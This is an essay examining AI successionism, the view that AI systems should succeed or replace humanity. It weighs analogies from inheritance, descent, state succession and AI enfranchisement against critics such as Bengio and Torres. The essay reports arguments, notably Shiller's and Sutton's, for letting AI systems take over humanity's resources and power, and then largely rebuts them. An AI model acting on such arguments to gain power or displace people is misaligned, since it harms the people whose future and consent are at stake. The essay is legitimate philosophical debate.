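Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel's report on a symposium in New York, describes AI successionists as people who think AI is our "rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if human beings went extinct. Of the three descriptions, this is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that a people survives, because under an old legal maxim nobody is the heir of a living person.

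A handoff to AI successors resembles a gift, while a replacement by them resembles a bequest. If Marta gives her house to her niece, she no longer owns it, but she is still alive to visit it and regret the gift. If she leaves the house to her niece in her will instead, she owns it and can change the will until she dies. Her niece then gets it only because Marta is no longer alive to own it.

A successor can take over from someone who has retired, such as a chief executive, or inherit from someone who has died. If no human beings are left, only the second sense applies, so anyone who speaks of AI successors in that case concedes that the people has died.

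A crown can pass from a dead king to his heir only because his people still exist. If a people died out, AI systems might own its land and govern themselves there, but their right to govern themselves would be new, like that of settlers in an empty country, rather than inherited from the people who died out.

International lawyers distinguish the continuity of a state from succession to it. A state that continues keeps its own treaties, debts and seats in international organizations. A successor takes responsibility for territory that belonged to another state, and which rights and duties come with that territory is a separate question. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia claimed to continue it and kept its permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Serbia and Montenegro made a similar claim about Yugoslavia in 1992, but the Security Council said the old Yugoslavia had ceased to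 exist, and the new one joined the UN as a new member in 2000. Russia was by far the largest part of the Soviet Union, but it also helped that most of the other former Soviet republics supported its claim, while the other former Yugoslav republics opposed Serbia and Montenegro's.

Other governments might likewise let AI systems keep the childless republic's seat at the UN. That would settle who is responsible for its treaties, but not whether its people still exists, because a state and a people are different things.

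A more useful test is whether the AI systems could refuse the republic's debts by declining its property. Grotius thought that a people still owes what it borrowed under an earlier government, because it is the same people. In many legal systems, an heir can look at the dead person's accounts and refuse the estate. The AI systems would be heirs if they could do the same, but if they owed the money whatever they did, that would be because they were the people that had borrowed it.

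Lavazza and Vilaça regard human extinction as a real loss. They want artificial "heirs" only as a fallback, in case a slow disaster such as climate change or a series of incurable viruses is ending humanity anyway.

### Children

Descent is a more promising description, because a people lives on through its children. Richard Sutton, who won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, in 2025, often compares AI systems to children. In the article quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was anything "sacred about human DNA".

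He is right about DNA as far as peoples are concerned. A baby born in Korea and adopted in Utrecht grows up Dutch. The great-grandchildren of Dutch emigrants to Michigan are Americans, whatever their genes. A child seems to become a member of a people by growing up under its laws, among members who accept her as one of them, and then sharing its decisions with older people for decades before they die. Having parents who are members usually brings this about, but it is neither necessary nor enough.

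So even if AI systems were our children, that alone would not make them members of any people. It is also unclear whose children they would be, because a language model learns from text written all over the world, and a company may run the same model in a hundred countries. Such a model is no more a child of the childless republic than of its neighbor. Moravec and Sutton are talking about descent from humanity as a whole, which foreigners share, so it cannot make an AI system a member of one particular people.

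Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, gives a more careful version that does not depend on parentage. He accepts Scheffler's claim that we need others to live after us, but argues that they need only think and value roughly as we do and carry on our knowledge, art and traditions, whether or not they are biologically human. Robots might do this, and might last longer than humans because they would not be prone to our diseases. He allows that we could have human children as well.

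This might console a historian of the last human generation, who could hope for readers, but it would not help a cancer researcher, because her successors would not get cancer. In reply to a related worry, Danaher suggests that robots might make up for such losses by achieving things that we value but cannot achieve ourselves. However, sharing a people's projects does not make anyone a member of that people. For example, a physicist in Osaka does not become Dutch by finishing work that a physicist in Leiden began.

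Grotius argues in *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease* that when a nation sends out a colony, the colonists become a new people with rights of their own. They are equal to those who stayed at home, though they owe the mother country respect. This may be the best model for AI systems as humanity's children, but a colony's survival does not preserve its mother city. When the Persians took Miletus in 494 BC, they killed or carried off most of its people, while its colonies around the Black Sea went on as before. The Athenians still grieved for Miletus, and fined a playwright whose tragedy about its fall had made the audience weep.

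Moravec's comparison has a further problem. Human parents die whether their children or AI systems succeed them, but the AI systems take the place of the human children who would otherwise have followed.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that it is "our choice" whether to consider AI systems part of humanity. He said we can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they are not us and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship would not settle much, because Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of them.

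Sutton's remark is truer of a people than of a species, because a people can decide to admit new members, as it does when foreigners become citizens, while nobody can join a species by a vote. For AI successors to become members, the people has to admit them while it still exists and then live with them, not just feel proud of them.

### Two million new voters

Bentham's Bulldog argues in an essay that one of the more promising ways to hand over power is to give digital minds economic and political rights, which would be in line with the liberal tradition of extending rights to beings whose welfare matters.

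Suppose a republic with 200 million human voters gives the vote to 2 million AI systems. The number of human voters stays the same, while the number of AI voters doubles every year.

| Years after the reform | AI voters | Human share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million | 99% |
| 3 | 16 million | 93% |
| 6 | 128 million | 61% |
| 7 | 256 million | 44% |
| 8 | 512 million | 28% |
| 10 | 2,048 million | 9% |

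For six years the humans have a safe majority and could repeal the reform by themselves. They lose that majority in year seven. If amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the vote, the AI voters can amend it alone in year eight. After twenty years there would be about two trillion AI voters, roughly ten thousand for each human voter.

Nobody has signed away any sovereignty, and nobody has died. There is no perpetual ruler, and elections take place on the usual dates.

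A people can remain the same people after a sudden increase in voters. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to most women over thirty and to the men who still lacked it. The electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million, so most of those who could vote that December were new voters, yet the British were plainly the same people. But the new voters had always lived under British laws and had just been through a war with everyone else, so they were members of the people long before they could vote. The AI systems would become members of the people and voters on the same day.

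Year seven is growth if the AI voters are members of the people. The people is then still sovereign and has only become larger, though humans are now a minority in it, as many groups are in their own countries. If the AI voters are not members, year seven is closer to conquest. One society now takes its laws from another, without having been invaded, and by Grotius's rule about provinces it is no longer a state.

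Rousseau thought that a true law must apply to everyone who makes it. AI voters would not go to school, wait for a hospital bed or draw a pension, so if they outvoted the humans on these matters, they would be making laws that applied only to the humans. Taxes, contracts, property and defence are more likely to concern both, provided that the law can bind an AI citizen. It is unclear, for example, what a prison sentence would mean to a system that can copy itself.

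Rousseau also thought that when one faction outweighs all the others, there is no longer a general will, and the winning view is only a private opinion. If the 256 million AI voters were copies of one model and nearly always voted alike, they would be such a faction. It would be odd to count them as 256 million citizens, especially if the company that made them could produce as many again before the next election. Defenders of this reform need AI voters who can disagree with one another and with their makers.

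Bentham's Bulldog argues that once digital minds are very numerous, the only way to prevent a handoff is to disenfranchise them. That may be true after they exist, but someone has to build each one, and a people that stopped building them at 2 million would not be disenfranchising anyone.

A people could also require important laws to win separate majorities among human and AI voters. Belgium does this for its French-speaking and Dutch-speaking members of parliament, so that the larger group cannot outvote the smaller. Such a rule would protect the humans however many AI voters there were. However, it would also treat the two groups as permanently separate, and the claim that AI voters continue the people depends on their belonging to the same people as the humans.

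### The last human citizen

Suppose the reform goes well. AI and human citizens live together in the republic for a century, while the humans gradually stop having children. Then the last human citizen dies. The next morning, the same courts sit under the same laws, and the AI citizens who served with her on the town council are still there.

On Grotius's river model, it is hard to name a day on which this people ended. Its population is gone, but the people may have survived. This is the strongest case for defenders of replacement, and it depends on when the AI systems joined. In the childless republic, by contrast, the AI systems take over the land and archives when hardly anyone is left. They are like the peasants and traders who lived in Capua after 211 BC and had the city's name and buildings but not its common life.

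A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter over drinks after the symposium that it was fine if humans did not survive, because AI systems had been trained on human text and so the human spirit would live on. Grotius also used the word "spirit", but he meant the sharing of civil life, which nobody can get from text alone. Livy and a great deal of Roman law survive, and millions of schoolchildren have learned Latin, but those children are not the Roman people.

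Gradual replacement by AI would not be enough to preserve a people, either. If a choir recruits a chess player whenever a singer leaves, it will eventually have no singers. The choir will then have ended, even if the club still meets in the same hall under the same name and no single departure ended it.

According to Grotius and Rousseau, a people lives under common laws and settles common business. AI citizens could perhaps continue to do both. But much of any republic's law concerns marriage, childhood, illness, old age and death, and most of that law would no longer apply to anyone. Grotius held that the Romans were one people under kings, consuls and emperors, but under all three they married, raised children and buried their dead. His account does not settle whether a people could survive a change this large. Anyone who claims it could would have to show that the AI citizens still share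 much more than a name and a set of statutes.

It may also matter whether the AI citizens can feel anything, since Grotius never had to consider whether the members of a people must be conscious. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, the philosopher Alexandre Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if we became brilliant at chess or the piano. A parliament of AI citizens in such a state could pass a budget, but none of them would feel any difference.

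Erler also describes a "benign" form of extinction, in which the human species ends but its individual members carry on in another form. This assumes that a person survives as long as her memories, beliefs and desires continue in the right way, even in a machine. If that is true, and the citizens of a republic all moved to machines, their people would keep its members as well as its institutions.

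*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that this possibility divides people who look forward to a posthuman future. Many in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves, and they object to AI successionists, who would let newly built machines displace us. Torres, a philosopher who has long criticised both groups, expects our species to die out either way, because posthumans who ran the world would see the remaining humans as useless and in the way. That prediction about what posthumans would care about could be wrong. They might choose to preserve humans, as people spend a good deal of money on keeping pandas. But the remaining humans would still depend on posthumans' goodwill to survive, much like the subjects of an AI ruler that had no need of them.

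### Would it be a good thing?

Even if a people does end, what follows it might be better. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues for this as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally important way, including consciousness.
2. We could spare them many of our defects, such as ageing and cruelty, so their lives could be much better than ours.
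3. Resources are limited, and the land and energy that keep human beings alive could support more of these better lives.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist.
5. So we should let humanity die out and devote its resources to artificial successors.

Shiller supports the fourth step with a comparison to climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own profit, even though many of the people who would suffer will owe their existence to that choice. He argues that if we may not make the future much worse for a small gain, it is hard to see why we wouldn't also have to make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice.

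One possible, though not decisive, reason to treat ruining the climate differently from never building the artificial creatures is that people will exist who suffer from a ruined climate. If we never build the creatures, none of them will exist to miss the better life they might have had, and our human grandchildren can hardly complain that we had them instead. Shiller would answer that policies often harm some future people and benefit others, and that we could hardly ever justify a policy if benefits to people who do not yet exist counted for nothing.

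Shiller answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that we might keep a token number of humans in small communities. He says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life as well. He accepts that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

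Others reach a similar view by thinking about consciousness. Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organised the New York symposium, wants us to build a "worthy successor". According to Vox, he compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asks why AI should not carry the flame if it can take it further. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella presents the astronomer as holding that we should step aside if AI systems are conscious. By that summary, Rees thinks losing our species would be less of a tragedy than wasting the chance of a much more diverse future.

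Much depends on whether the successors are conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça would accept heirs that were rational without being conscious, but Erler doubts that a world of such heirs would have much value. He imagines systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human, advancing every field with no conscious being left to appreciate it. Danaher argues that we can only infer that other people are conscious, mainly from their behavior, and that we should judge robots the same way. But other people also have brains like ours. A system trained on human descriptions of feelings would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any, so we could replace ourselves with successors that felt nothing without anyone ever finding out.

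Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to us, whatever their worth to the cosmos. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) compares the wish for a superior successor with twentieth-century eugenics, which favoured some groups within the species over others. The comparison is strongest against anyone who would impose replacement by force, as eugenicists imposed sterilisation, and weaker against Shiller, who would let everyone refuse.

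*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea spreads because people building a technology they think might destroy humanity want to see themselves as good, and find it a relief to believe that being replaced would be no great loss. This may well be true of some of them, but it does not show that they are wrong. Shiller says something similar about his opponents, comparing their attachment to their own species to a bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

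Someone can also share the successionists' hopes and still oppose replacement. Humanity has a long record of surviving and renewing itself, and AI systems have none. Destroying us might be much easier for them than lasting without us. If so, they would not outlast us for long, and the successionists' hopes would go unfulfilled.

### Who could choose it?

Even if Shiller is right that the successors' lives would be better than ours, that would not give anyone the right to replace us with them. Marta's neighbour has no right to move a family of five into her house, even if they would benefit more from it than she does alone.

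Shiller says that his argument does not justify suicide or forcing replacement on anyone, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final choice to each of us. Humanity would instead end because later generations were smaller or were never born. His argument therefore gives each couple a reason to have no children, without giving anyone the authority to decide for others. If a minority kept having children, a smaller humanity would live on alongside its successors.

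But Shiller also wants to move resources from humans to machines, and couples cannot make that decision in private. If a government gave farmland to data centres until young families could not afford food or a home, it might end a people without banning births. Those who had wanted children could object to this public decision just as they could to a ban.

In the *Wired* interview, Moravec relies on a different kind of choice. People will buy a robot that cleans the house, he says, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and then a cleverer one that advises them because it loves them. Nobody will force them to. But a customer who buys a cleaning robot is deciding how to get her house cleaned. None of these purchases is a decision to end humanity, even when they are taken together. Moravec also says that progress is "inflicted on people" in the same way as evolution, and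 it is hard to see how something inflicted on people could be their choice.

Sutton thinks that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. He gave Patel four reasons: no government or consensus lets humanity act with a single point of view, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and in time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. The first reason is meant to explain why nobody can stop the process, but it also implies that nobody can agree to it on humanity's behalf.

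Later in the interview, Sutton says that any change should be voluntary. If this applies to replacement, everyone must be able to refuse, and a single people that refused could keep humanity going. He also warns against thinking that being here first entitles us to control the future. That warning seems to apply equally to anyone who builds successors in order to decide what the universe will contain.

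Lavazza and Vilaça note that people would disagree about which human traits their heirs should have, and that an emergency might leave no time for democratic procedures. They suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm choose the traits. This could help a people that had agreed in advance to use it. Otherwise, somebody would still need the right to apply this method to everyone else.

Perhaps a people may end itself if all its members freely choose to have no children, but it does not follow that it may decide what comes after it. If it leaves only empty land, its neighbours can settle there or leave it empty. But if it leaves behind AI systems that can multiply, arm themselves and last for ever, the neighbours will have to live beside them without having had any say. They would have good reason to demand one, even if they had no right to stop the people from dying out.

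Replacing all of humanity would affect every people at once, and no existing body has the authority to choose it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. The comparison leaves out consent, since a bootloader has no life to lose and nobody needs its permission to move on to the next program.

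Sutton told the magazine Jacobin that the "light of humanity" could go on without "meat humans". When its reporter put this to Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, he replied that people who want this are "playing dice with humanity's future", and that he personally thinks it should be a crime (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). Even excellent odds that the successors would be conscious and happy would not entitle anyone to take that risk without asking the people whose future is at stake.
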